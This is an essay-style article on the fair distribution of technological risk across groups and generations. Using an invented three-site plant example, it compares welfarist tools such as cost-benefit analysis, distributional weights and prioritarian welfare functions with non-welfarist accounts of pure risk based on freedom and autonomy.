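# Fair Distribution of Technological Risk Between Social Groups and Generations: Non-Welfarist Principles and Their Use for AI

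## What does it mean to distribute a risk, and what makes a principle for it non-welfarist?

The fair distribution of technological risk, a topic in moral and political philosophy and in public policy, concerns who should bear the dangers of useful technologies. Power stations, chemical works, pesticides, waste stores and, more recently, artificial intelligence benefit many people and expose some, often different people, to a chance of injury or death. Governments decide who bears these risks whenever they license a plant, set an emission limit or choose the route of a pipeline, even if they consider only the total harm and never discuss its distribution.

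Moral philosophers came late to the subject of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), they mostly judged actions whose results they took as given, and left probabilities to decision theory, the study of rational choice. To show what this leaves out, the entry compares a man who throws a brick from a high building at a person below with one who throws it without checking whether anyone is there. A probability calculation does not obviously capture the moral difference between them.

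Those who have since taken up the subject disagree mainly about what to measure when judging fairness. Welfarists hold that only people's well-being matters in the end, and that a distribution of risk is fair if it produces the right pattern of well-being. Their critics hold that other things matter too, such as freedom, rights or a fair division of burdens.

### Risk, individual risk and expected deaths

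In technical usage, "risk" can mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Here, a risk is a chance that a harm will occur, described by how probable and how severe the harm is. Keeping probability and severity separate helps with questions of distribution.

In one sense, a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured by the number of people killed, the risk is the expected number of deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power, brought this use of "risk" into risk analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some analysts now regard it as the only correct one.

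There is another route to the same figure. Individual risk is one person's probability of suffering the harm, usually per year. Adding up the individual risks of death of everyone in the exposed group gives the expected deaths:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The formula holds whether the deaths would come one at a time or all together. This makes it convenient, but it also means that E carries no information about which will happen.

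A risk imposition is an act or policy that exposes other people to a risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Neither p nor E includes who creates the risk and with what intention, whether the people exposed agreed to it, or who benefits.

People also rarely know probabilities exactly, except in games with fair dice and coins. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a component with a long service record as known, but for a new type of component they have to rely on expert estimates and keep revising them.

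### Three sites for one plant

Suppose a government must choose one of three sites for a hazardous plant, and the plant would bring the same benefits to the same region whichever site it chooses. The figures are invented.

| Site | People at risk | Individual risk of death per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance of a year with no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, each independently | 1 | about 37% |
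| B | 1,000 poor residents | 9 in 10,000, each independently | 0.9 | about 41% |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000, all in the same accident | 1 | 99.9999% |

A regulator who minimises expected deaths picks B, which on average causes one fewer death per decade than A. But each resident of B faces 900 times the individual risk of a person at A. Over forty years, a resident of B has roughly a 1 in 28 chance of being killed by the plant, compared with 1 in 25,000 at A. The encyclopedia gives a more extreme case, in which one option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the regulator would choose the first option.

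The same regulator has no preference between A and C. Individual risk does not distinguish them either, since everyone at both sites faces one chance in a million of dying. The sites differ in how correlated the deaths are. At A, ten or more deaths in one year would happen about once in nine million years, whereas at C either everyone dies or no one does.

Engineers meet this problem in practice. If three safety valves each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion, but a single fire in the hall can destroy all three. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence may think the case is A when it is closer to C.

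Many people would accept more expected deaths to avoid a disaster like C. If every death counts equally and deaths add up, this preference violates the rule of maximising expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are). The rule requires preferring a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die to a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, because the first option has half as many expected deaths.

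The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, distinguishes two ways of criticizing a moral principle. A case-implication critique compares a stark result of the principle in a particular case with intuition. A prior-principle critique tests whether the principle is consistent with a more fundamental one. The argument from site B is a case-implication critique, and those who count expected deaths can answer it with the prior principle that equal interests deserve equal weight. The philosopher Richard Hare thought that this principle leads to utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

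The reply is strong here. If the plant goes to A instead of B, one more person dies every ten years on average, and that person loses as much as any victim at B would have. Anyone who rejects B has to explain why avoiding its concentration of risk justifies the extra death.

### Reducing risks and sharing them

People want more of most goods but less risk, and they want both to be shared fairly. Removing a hazard reduces risk and leaves none to be shared unfairly. For example, if a factory replaces a flammable material with one that cannot burn, no one has to bear a fire risk. When some danger has to remain, reducing risk can conflict with sharing it fairly, as it does at A and B.

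Neither aim is plausible alone. Reducing total risk without regard to fairness leads to B. If fairness means only equality, a plant that exposed all one million people to the risk that the residents of B face would be fair, but it would kill about 900 people a year. A principle for distributing risk therefore has to specify how much extra total risk, if any, a fairer spread is worth.

The idea of distributing a probability is also odd. A government can take a sum of money from one person and give the same sum to another, but it cannot do this with a risk, because moving a risk changes its size. If a hazardous facility is moved, for example, the risk depends on how many people live near the new site, and on the ground and wind there.

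Shares of risk also depend on information. Suppose measurements at A later show that the wind carries the plant's emissions towards 100,000 of the million inhabitants and away from the rest. Each of those 100,000 then faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and the others face none. The plant has not changed and expected deaths are still 1, but the original distribution was equal only relative to what the regulator knew before the measurements.

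One proposal for combining the aims has two steps. The regulator first asks whether the activity is justified, given both the level of risk and its spread. If it is, and some people still bear more risk than others, the regulator then tries to even out their position through consent, precaution and compensation. At B this might mean asking the residents to agree to the plan, fitting better filters and paying those who stay. People also disagree about whether paying poor people repairs the unfairness or exploits it.

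### Before and after the outcome

A distribution of risk can seem fair or unfair depending on when one assesses it. An ex ante judgement is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while an ex post judgement is based on how people fare in each possible outcome.

Ex ante, site A is equal. Everyone has the same prospect, and it is a good one because the risk of death is only one in a million per year. Ex post, nobody dies in about 37% of years, exactly one person dies in another 37%, and two or more die in the remaining 26%. In every year with a death, the outcome is unequal, because one or more people have lost their lives while everyone else is unharmed.

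The two views also give people different grounds for complaint. Ex ante, each inhabitant can object to facing a one-in-a-million chance of death, but this is a weak objection to a useful plant. Ex post, someone will very probably have died eventually, and an objection on that person's behalf is as strong as an objection can be.

Ex post evaluation here means weighing all the possible outcomes in advance, which differs from judging in hindsight. Suppose engineers leave a weak bridge as it is before a heavy transport crosses it, although it has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge happens to hold. On the theory that only the actual result counts, the engineers decided correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this theory as one that utilitarians could adopt, and remarks that it contradicts common moral intuitions. An ex post evaluation would also include the possible collapse.

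Site C is exactly like A ex ante but more equal ex post, because in each possible outcome all the inhabitants share one fate. A person who cared only about ex post equality would therefore choose C, even though it is the site that could wipe out a whole population. Inequality and disaster are separate concerns, and a principle that addresses one may make the other worse.

A regulator who wants to respect both ex ante and ex post aims faces a well-known obstacle in the general case. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a planner and all the individuals maximise expected utility, and the planner follows the individuals wherever they agree, then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. This leaves no room for a separate concern with how the final outcomes are spread. *Evaluating life or death prospects* examines the narrower case in which each person either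 lives or dies, starting with two people whose risks are independent and then extending the analysis to larger groups and linked risks. In this case there are more ways to respect both aims together than in the general one, though the aims still conflict.

### Welfarism and its rivals

The term "welfarism" owes its standard meaning to Sen. On his definition, a welfarist judges how good a state of affairs is entirely by the utilities that people have in it, where utility stands for a person's level of well-being. Once the welfarist knows those levels, no other fact about the situation can alter the verdict. In symbols,

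W = f(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

where W is the goodness of the situation and u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the people in it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), who defends the view, notes that the entries can stand for the satisfaction of preferences or for happiness, which gives two versions of it.

The definition does not fix the function f. Utilitarians use the sum, so, as Sen complains, the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. The choice of site B is an example. But a welfarist can instead judge a situation by its worst-off person, breaking ties by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Another option is prioritarianism, which gives a gain in well-being more weight the worse off its recipient is. If everyone would lose the same amount of well-being by dying, a prioritarian needs to give losses among the poor residents of B only a little over 11% more weight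 than losses at A to prefer A.

Concern for the worse off therefore does not make a principle non-welfarist. People often say that the philosopher John Rawls judges a society by the utility of its worst-off member. Sen points out that this is a mistake, because Rawls measures advantage by "social primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income. Rawls's theory is non-welfarist because it uses this measure instead of utility.

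Suppose there are two versions of site B, with the same risks, deaths and level of well-being for every person. In one, the residents saw the risk figures and voted to accept the plant, while in the other the company hid the figures from them. The utilities are identical, so any function f gives both versions the same value. Someone who still thinks the second version is worse, after checking that nobody's well-being differs, holds a non-welfarist principle.

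Welfarists have good answers to this. Real cases hardly ever come in such pairs, because people who discover that a company has deceived them become afraid and distrustful, and their lives go worse for it. Welfarists also value freedom, consent and a clean environment as far as these contribute to well-being, which they do a great deal. Ng limits welfarism to the assessment of consequences, so on his reading a welfarist can grant that the two versions have equally good consequences and leave open whether the company's act was wrong on other grounds. The critics reply that a wrong done to the residents should count even without evidence that it distressed them.

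Non-welfarists disagree about what welfarism leaves out. Some say it is freedom, because a danger that others create can close off choices and plans even if the harm never comes. Others say that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, though this right must sometimes give way, since otherwise nobody could drive a car through a town. Contractualists hold that supporters of a principle permitting the plant must be able to justify it to each resident of B separately, and not only to the region as a whole. Another group appeals to fair shares. In 2010, for example, the political theorist Maria Paola Ferretti proposed treating risk as a burden of cooperation, which the members of a society must divide fairly if their common arrangements are to work.

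## How do welfare-based regulators share out risk?

The non-welfarist proposals respond to cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use. Officials estimate the money value of a safety rule's benefits and compare it with the rule's cost. They value a benefit by what people would pay for it, as a rough guide to how much it adds to their well-being. The result often determines who will live with a danger, even when officials only meant to find out whether a rule was worth its cost.

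### From deaths averted to net benefit

Suppose the hazardous plant stands at site A, where it causes one expected death a year among a million people. The regulator is considering a filter that would halve the risk, at a cost of $4 million a year. The filter would avert 0.5 expected deaths a year, and to compare this with the cost, analysts need a value for averting one death. They use the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people pay, or say they would pay, for small reductions in risk:

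value of a statistical life = payment per person / reduction in individual risk

If people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A hundred thousand such people would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure doesn't mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die, and analysts cannot infer from it what anyone would pay to escape near-certain death.

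At this value the filter's benefits are $5 million a year and its net benefit is $1 million, so it passes. A positive net benefit means that those who gain from the rule could compensate those who lose and still be better off. They do not have to pay the compensation, so a rule can pass while leaving some people permanently worse off. Where a rule saves lives far in the future, analysts usually discount those lives.

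### One value for every life

Willingness to pay for safety rises with income, because richer people have more to spend. Suppose the people at A earn the median income, those at B earn half of it, and everyone would pay the same share of their income for a given reduction in risk. The residents' choices then imply a value of $10 million per life at A and $5 million at B. The same filter at B would avert 0.45 deaths a year, which is worth $2.25 million at B's value per life, so the filter fails. It would pass if the regulator used A's value, which makes the benefit $4.5 million.

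American and British agencies generally assign the same value to every death, whatever the person's income. This already departs from willingness to pay, and in this example it doubles the weight of the residents of B. It matters even more for the choice of site, because a regulator who used people's own valuations would count a death at B as half a death at A, and would prefer B even if the plant killed almost twice as many people there. A uniform value removes this bias, but the regulator still chooses B, because 0.9 deaths cost $1 million less than one.

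Whether a uniform value helps the poor depends on who pays for the protection. If the plant's owners pay for the filter at B out of profits, each of the thousand residents gets free protection that they value at $2,250 a year. If the residents pay through their electricity bills, each pays $4,000 a year for it and would rather have kept the money for rent or food. A welfarist has to take that preference seriously, even though it reflects a small budget and the residents might want the filter as much as anyone if they had the median income.

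### Weighting money by income

Instead of adjusting only the value of life, a regulator can adjust every dollar. An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the analyst multiplies each person's gains and losses by

weight = (median income / income)^ε

Here ε is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ε is 1.4, a person with 1% more income gets about 1.4% less well-being from an extra dollar.

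| Income | ε = 1 | ε = 1.3 | ε = 1.4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4.00 | 6.06 | 6.96 | 16.00 |
| Half the median | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 4.00 |
| The median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends such weights on the grounds that they make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of well-being, whoever receives it. The weights correct the measurement of well-being but give no priority to the worse off as such, so a utilitarian who cares only about the sum of well-being has as much reason to use them as a prioritarian.

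The United States had official weights of this kind for less than fifteen months. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulation for the president, tells agencies how to analyse rules in a document called Circular A-4. The 2003 version asked agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups, but gave no weights. In November 2023, after receiving 4,498 public submissions and nine peer reviews (OMB 2023), OMB replaced it with a version that offered weights as an option. According to Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, OMB set ε at 1.4. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and policy, used 1.3.

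OMB exempted risks of death from the weights because it reasoned that a uniform value of life already makes the same adjustment. This is exactly true only if willingness to pay for safety rises with income at the same rate ε at which the value of a dollar falls. Viscusi, an economist who had praised the draft overall as a peer reviewer, objects that the evidence does not support such a complete offset. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, as in the example of site B, weighting raises the residents' own value of life from $5 million to $13.2 million, above the $10 million at A. Viscusi regards such unequal values as inequities in protection. Yet they would change the choice of site, since 0.9 deaths at B would be valued at $11.9 million, whereas the 2023 weights, with the exemption, leave the plant among the poor.

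Viscusi also argues that weighting property losses can be very inefficient. Suppose a rule saves someone on half the median income $1,000 in flood damage and costs someone on the median income $2,000. The rule would pass a weighted cost-benefit test because the weighted benefit is $2,640, which exceeds the cost. But if the second person instead paid the first $1,500 directly, both would be better off than under the rule. This is a good reason to prefer taxes and transfers, though a weaker one where the government won't make them.

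Other objections are practical. An analyst who wants to weight the cost of a filter has to know whether shareholders, customers or workers end up paying it, and what they earn. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) discusses such problems of modelling and data. The economist Blomquist recommended basing the main estimate on conventional market values and showing the effects on different groups next to it, so that the decision-maker can weigh them (*Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*). This leaves the value judgement to someone with the authority to make it, but also allows that person to ignore the distribution altogether.

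In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one, which is now in force again. The executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and caps the total cost of new regulations. The cap covers only costs, so the filter at A would use up $4 million of an agency's allowance however many lives it saved. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that the administration has told agencies to decide which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, without regard to benefits and costs.

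An October 2025 memo from the OMB office that reviews regulations went further. Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst at that office, reports in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that agencies no longer have to quantify certain benefits of deregulation, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". Freedom is one of the values that non-welfarists want regulators to count. But the memo's list covers only the benefits of removing rules, so it leaves out any freedom that people near a plant lose when a rule protecting them is repealed.

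### Social welfare functions

The legal scholar Matthew Adler has proposed replacing cost-benefit analysis with a method that drops money as the common unit. The analyst estimates each person's well-being in each outcome, on a scale that allows comparisons between people, and then ranks the outcomes by a social welfare function, a formula that turns all those numbers into one. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, set out the two main versions. A utilitarian adds up the utilities. A prioritarian first puts each of them through a function g, and then adds:

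W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The function g always increases, but at a decreasing rate, so a gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The square root is one such function. Suppose one person is at welfare level 3 and another is at level 1. A utilitarian is indifferent about which of them gains a unit. A prioritarian using square roots gets √4 + √1 = 3 if the better-off person gains it and √3 + √2 ≈ 3.15 if the worse-off person does, and so prefers the second.

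The same function can reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose a person at A has a lifetime well-being of 100, or 60 if the plant kills them early, while a resident of B has 80 or 40. Either of them would lose 40 units by dying early. A utilitarian counts an expected loss of 40 at A and 36 at B, and picks B. A prioritarian who uses square roots counts a loss of 2.25 for each death at A and 2.62 for each death at B. The expected losses are then 2.25 at A and 2.36 at B, so the prioritarian picks A. This reversal depends on the poor having as much to lose as the rich. If an early death means a loss of 50 units at A but only 35 at B, because residents of B would have had fewer good years ahead, both pick B.

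Adler favours a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, with a parameter γ for aversion to inequality:

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

As γ approaches zero, the ranking becomes utilitarian, and as it grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters. Using square roots corresponds to γ = 0.5. In the example with levels 3 and 1, a gain of 1 for the worse-off person then counts as much as a gain of about 1.6 for the better-off person. At γ = 2, the same gain of 1 outweighs any gain for the better-off person, however large. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom call the choice of γ "inherently normative", though they suggest studies of people's attitudes could inform it.

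Prioritarians give priority to people who are badly off, which is different from spreading risk evenly. The philosopher James Lenman describes a population of 20 million in which each person faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy lowers everyone's risk to 1 in a million and the expected deaths to 20. Another lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which lowers the expected deaths to 11.

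Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom use the case to argue that a theory of risk must be able to weigh efficiency against equity. Their prioritarianism gives the equal policy little support. If all 20 million people are otherwise equally well off, every death counts the same ex post, so the policy with 11 deaths ranks higher. A prioritarian could instead apply g ex ante, to each person's expected well-being. But with survival at 1 and death at 0, everyone's expected well-being is so close to 1 that the equal policy would rank higher only if γ exceeded 100,000.

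### Making room for responsibility

A prioritarian regulator must also decide whether it matters how people came to be badly off. Richard Arneson's responsibility-catering prioritarianism gives less weight to losses that people bring on themselves by choice. It draws on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, the result of gambles that a person could have declined, and brute luck, which is all other luck.

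Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom build personal responsibility into the prioritarian formula by replacing a person's utility with the utility one could normally expect for someone in the same circumstances. In their example, Jack, a non-smoker, has a utility of 90 and Jill, a smoker, has 70. A general health programme would give each of them 4 units, and a programme for smoking-related diseases would give Jill 8. An ordinary prioritarian chooses the programme for Jill. If Jill is fully responsible for smoking, her utility counts as 90 too, and the general programme ranks higher. If she also has a disability that would put a typical non-smoker at 80, her utility counts as 80, and the programme for smoking-related diseases ranks higher again.

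The paper applies this idea cautiously, noting that smoking may not be a free choice, that a person who takes a dangerous job to survive has little control over the risk, and that nobody deserves a particular kind of energy system. The same caution should apply to a resident who stays at B because rents are low. The idea also has a conceptual drawback. Two outcomes with identical well-being for everyone can differ in value because people had different degrees of choice, so the theory is no longer welfarist in Sen's sense, although it still requires regulators to produce the best consequences.

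### A fair lottery and Fleurbaey's answer

Harsanyi's theorem pushes a planner who respects everyone's expected utility towards a weighted sum of utilities. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond replied with a case in which the sum seems to miss something. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a version with one donated kidney and two patients who have an equal claim to it. Many people think the doctor should toss a coin. With utilities of 4 for the patient who gets the kidney and 0 for the other, the options are these:

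| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

Whether we flip a coin or simply choose a patient, one patient ends up with 4 and the other with 0. If it does not matter which patient gets which, the two options have equally good results in every possible case. The principle of State Dominance then implies that they are equally good overall, so the coin adds nothing. The objection applies to an ex post prioritarian as much as to a utilitarian. It also applies to burdens. If one of two similar towns must host a dangerous plant, drawing lots seems fairer than simply naming a town.

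One could avoid the problem by caring about equality of prospects, which the coin provides. The economist Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, thinks this solution has too serious a drawback. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. In both cases the final distribution will be much worse than it is now. If nobody's expected well-being falls, someone who looks only at prospects must call the change harmless despite being certain that it will be a disaster.

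Fleurbaey therefore keeps State Dominance and answers Diamond by revising the utility figures. He argues that if an outcome of 4 and 0 is better after a fair lottery than without one, then something relevant is missing from the figures, because Bob had a chance of winning. Once the analyst includes that chance, the coin toss ranks higher. The philosopher John Broome defends the same move. It preserves the formal theory, but whether it preserves welfarism depends on whether having had a chance makes Bob's life go better. If the lottery is fairer but leaves Bob no better off, the welfarist is counting fairness as utility. Bradley and Stefánsson are more open to counting chances. In their account, chances are themselves goods that people can care about, so a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of getting one.

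Fleurbaey also criticizes ordinary ex post prioritarianism. Suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob a shared gamble, in which both get a well-being of 4 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, or give both 1.5 for certain. Both prefer the gamble, which has an expected utility of 2 for each, and it cannot make them unequal. Yet a planner who maximizes the expected sum of the square roots of their well-being chooses the certain 1.5. Fleurbaey instead finds, for each possible outcome, the equal level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then takes the expected value of those levels. The shared gamble then scores 2, more than the certain 1.5. If one person were bound to get 4 and the other 0, the score would be only 1, because with square roots that distribution is as good as 1 each.

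Fleurbaey's criterion penalises unequal outcomes, so it favours site C over A. With square roots, it would do so even if the accident at C were almost twice as likely. Fleurbaey accepts the general point. He thinks people wish to avoid shared catastrophes because they worry about the generations that would follow, and that an analyst should include those generations in the population from the start. He also admits that the criterion makes it hard in practice to assess a policy for the people it affects without knowing how well off everyone else is, including people who have already died.

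### What the welfarist can claim, and what the critics miss

Despite these disputes, welfarists can use a social welfare function and estimates of well-being to rank every available option, even in the many real cases where each one harms somebody. Their rivals find this difficult. The function also takes account of how many people are affected. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom remark that it should matter whether ten people or ten million face the same small risk. And if one rule saves five lives and another saves one at the same cost, a regulator who refuses to compare them may let four more people die without any reason that could be given to them.

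Welfarists who use distributional weights or a prioritarian function also can't fairly be accused of indifference to the poor. Both methods can favour the poor a little or a great deal, and a regulator who uses them must state how much, whereas one who speaks only of fairness need not.

The philosopher Carl Cranor, a long-standing critic of cost-benefit analysis, objects on different grounds. He lists nine features that bear on whether a risk is acceptable, and most concern how people come to face it: whether they chose it or others imposed it, whether they knew of it and could control it, and who created it. A climber may accept a high risk on a mountain because climbing is central to her life. Cranor thinks this does not entitle a company to expose her to a risk from its chimney, even if the probability and the harm are the same.

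Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom reply that consequentialists can accommodate all nine features on the list. They treat six as matters of choice and responsibility, which their adjusted utilities can reflect, and the other three as ordinary facts about benefits, harms and people's plans. They add that someone who creates a risk for two equally well-off people should pay for the protection. This answers much of the complaint about consent, but it departs from strict welfarism.

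Distributional weighting does less to account for the relation between those who gain and those who bear the risk. Suppose the plant at B supplies a rich city a hundred kilometres away, whose inhabitants voted to put it there. Distributional weights reduce the value of the city's gains because its inhabitants are rich, and would reduce it by just as much if the same gains had put nobody in danger. The residents of B may object less to the city's wealth than to the city putting them in danger without asking, and no weighting of their well-being takes that into account.

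## What does a person lose by being exposed to a risk that never materialises?

Most people who live near a hazardous plant never come to harm from it. Anyone who wants to share out risk fairly has to explain what, if anything, these people have lost.

Suppose Nora, a resident of site B, drinks from a well. For a year the plant leaks a solvent into it, which gives her a 9 in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer. She never develops the cancer, nobody tells her about the leak, and she dies of something else at ninety. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used the term "pure risk" for a risk like this, which never turns into harm.

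The law of negligence gives Nora no claim. Adar and Perry (2023) explain in *Negligence Without Harm* that a claimant has to prove actual damage, and that exposure to a risk is not enough, even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. They want to change this rule. One reason to keep it would be that Nora has lost nothing.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that a risk of harm is itself a harm. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, she reasons that people prefer not to face a chance of harm, other things being equal. They have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and whoever damages that interest makes them worse off. The risks she means are objective probabilities, such as the frequency of cancer among people who drink water like Nora's. On this view, the leak harmed Nora during that year, whatever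 happened later.

Bowen (2022) objects in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* that people usually want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid the harm. He compares this with a man who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. It snows, but he doesn't go, and the snow does him no good. In the same way, Nora would have wanted clean water only because she did not want cancer, and she never got cancer, so clean water would have done her no good. Some people may want to be safe for its own sake, but then the leak would harm them and not neighbours who lack that desire, which is hard to believe.

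Bowen also has an objection that doesn't depend on why people dislike risk. Two people face chances of 0.5 and 0.25 of the same electric shock, which would do each of them 100 units of harm. If the risk is itself a harm in proportion to its probability, they suffer 50 and 25 units before anything happens. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, even though they seem to have suffered equally.

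Finkelstein answers that the harm of the outcome absorbs the harm of the risk, so both totals are 100. But then the shock itself makes one person worse off by 50 units and the other by 75. A defender could compare the risk to a deposit, which reduces the amount owed at the end. This explains the figures for people who get the shock, but not what Nora's deposit bought or why nobody returned it when she stayed healthy. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

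Even if Finkelstein is right, her view gives little support to non-welfarism. A welfarist who measures well-being by the satisfaction of preferences can count Nora's frustrated preference as a loss of well-being. And if officials value safety by what people will pay to avoid small risks, their figures already include any dislike of the risk itself. Adding a separate amount for exposure would count that dislike twice.

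*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) defends a narrower thesis about people who create a risk because they want the harm. Someone who shoots at a stranger and misses has treated the stranger as a target. Placani thinks this sets back the victim's interest in dignity, even if the victim never finds out. The company did not want Nora to get cancer, so her case falls outside the main argument, though Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks may offend dignity too.

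Rowe replies that the insult doesn't require a risk. If a woman plays Russian roulette on an unsuspecting man with a round she believes is live, she wrongs him even if the round is a blank and he could not have died. So if the company insulted Nora, a regulator would need to examine how the company behaved, and her probability of cancer would be at most evidence of that.

### Options that are no longer safe

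The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the person loses some autonomy. He follows Joseph Raz, who held that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of acceptable options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk does the same. If a bullet passes just beside a man's head without his noticing, he has still lost the freedom to move safely to that side.

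Nora lost the option of drinking safe water from her well, though she didn't know it. A person can lack an option without knowing it, as Bowen illustrates with someone who chooses between two doors, unaware that one is locked. She takes the unlocked door and gets what she wanted, but on Oberdiek's view her choice was less autonomous than she thought.

The account has trouble explaining why it is wrong to put people at risk when they can't make use of options. Placani imagines someone shooting at a patient in a coma. The patient has no freedom of movement to lose, yet the shot seems at least as wrong as one fired at someone awake. Bowen makes the same point about babies. If the solvent had also reached a nursery's water supply, a regulator who looked only at autonomy would have to disregard the infants. Someone could reasonably reply that autonomy explains the wrong in some cases and something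 else explains it in others, but this gives up Oberdiek's stronger claim that the moral significance of pure risks lies in the narrowing of people's options.

It is also unclear how large Nora's loss of options must be before it counts. If she could have drunk bottled water and still had plenty of good choices, her range of options was arguably adequate throughout. Oberdiek's defenders could say that every lost option reduces autonomy a little, but they would then need a way to add up options.

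### Counting what a person is free to do

Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, proposes such a sum. She drops the requirement of autonomy and treats a person's overall freedom as the range of actions that nothing external impedes. Imposing a risk on someone reduces this range. Ferretti wants to establish this "without reference to welfare indicators", so that a society could share out risk and compensate people for it without first measuring their well-being. Her reason for caring about the total is still moral. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) report in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that her view is broadly Kantian and that she thinks respect for others as moral agents includes leaving them a certain measure of freedom.

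The idea of measuring overall freedom comes from the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. Steiner's basic measure is a fraction:

freedom = actions open to the person / (actions open + actions that others prevent)

Counting actions one by one can mislead, because some actions rule out others. A robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves the victim able to keep the money or stay alive, but not both. Carter therefore counts sets of actions that a person could perform together.

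Suppose Nora can drink well water or bottled water this year, and stay or move away next year. That gives four combinations. If the solvent killed everyone who drank it, she could not complete the two that begin with well water, so only two would remain. The actual danger is much smaller. One way to include it is to weight each combination by the probability that nothing will stop her from completing it. The two that begin with well water then count as 0.9991 each, and her total falls from 4 to 3.9982.

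A neighbour who can't afford bottled water starts with two combinations and ends with 1.9982. She loses the same amount as Nora, but twice as large a share of what she had. We can assess how the loss is distributed without knowing how either woman feels.

Counting lost combinations becomes a problem when a regulator compares different kinds of losses. If Nora also has a third choice, between walking to work by a footpath or by the road, she has eight combinations. If the company locks the footpath, she loses four of them. If it leaks solvent into the well, she loses 0.0036 of a combination. By this count, locking the path is more than a thousand times worse than the leak, although almost anyone would prefer a locked path to solvent in their drinking water.

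The obvious remedy, giving more weight to options that matter more, brings back the welfare indicators if those options matter because they contribute to Nora's well-being. Carter resists such weights because he thinks freedom has value apart from the value of particular options. He argues that people change their minds and cannot know now what they will want later, so they have reason to keep options open, whatever those options are. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that freedom of choice is not valuable in itself, because the conditions for such value cannot all be met together. Carter's point about changing one's mind could still hold, since freedom would still be useful for purposes that nobody can yet name.

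But it does not make the verdict on the footpath more credible. Ferretti's measure works best where a regulator compares how the same hazard affects different people, as with Nora and her neighbour, because the regulator then mostly avoids having to decide which options matter. To compare a leak with a locked path, the regulator has to weight the options. The weights could be based on something other than well-being, such as what people need to pursue any plan at all, but someone would have to choose and defend them.

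Rowe's main argument against counting risk as a harm also bears on this account. He describes a machine that draws one of twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at an unsuspecting man if it draws number 13. A guardian who learned from a perfect predictor that another ball would come up would pay nothing to remove the risk, because the machine affects the man no more than an empty gun would. Similarly, a perfect predictor might have known that Nora's body would repair the damage, in which case she could have completed all her combinations.

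Ferretti can answer that regulators have no perfect predictor and must judge people's freedom ex ante, on the information they have. But then what Nora loses is prospects, as they looked from outside at the time, and she may not have lost any action she could in fact have performed.

### At someone else's mercy

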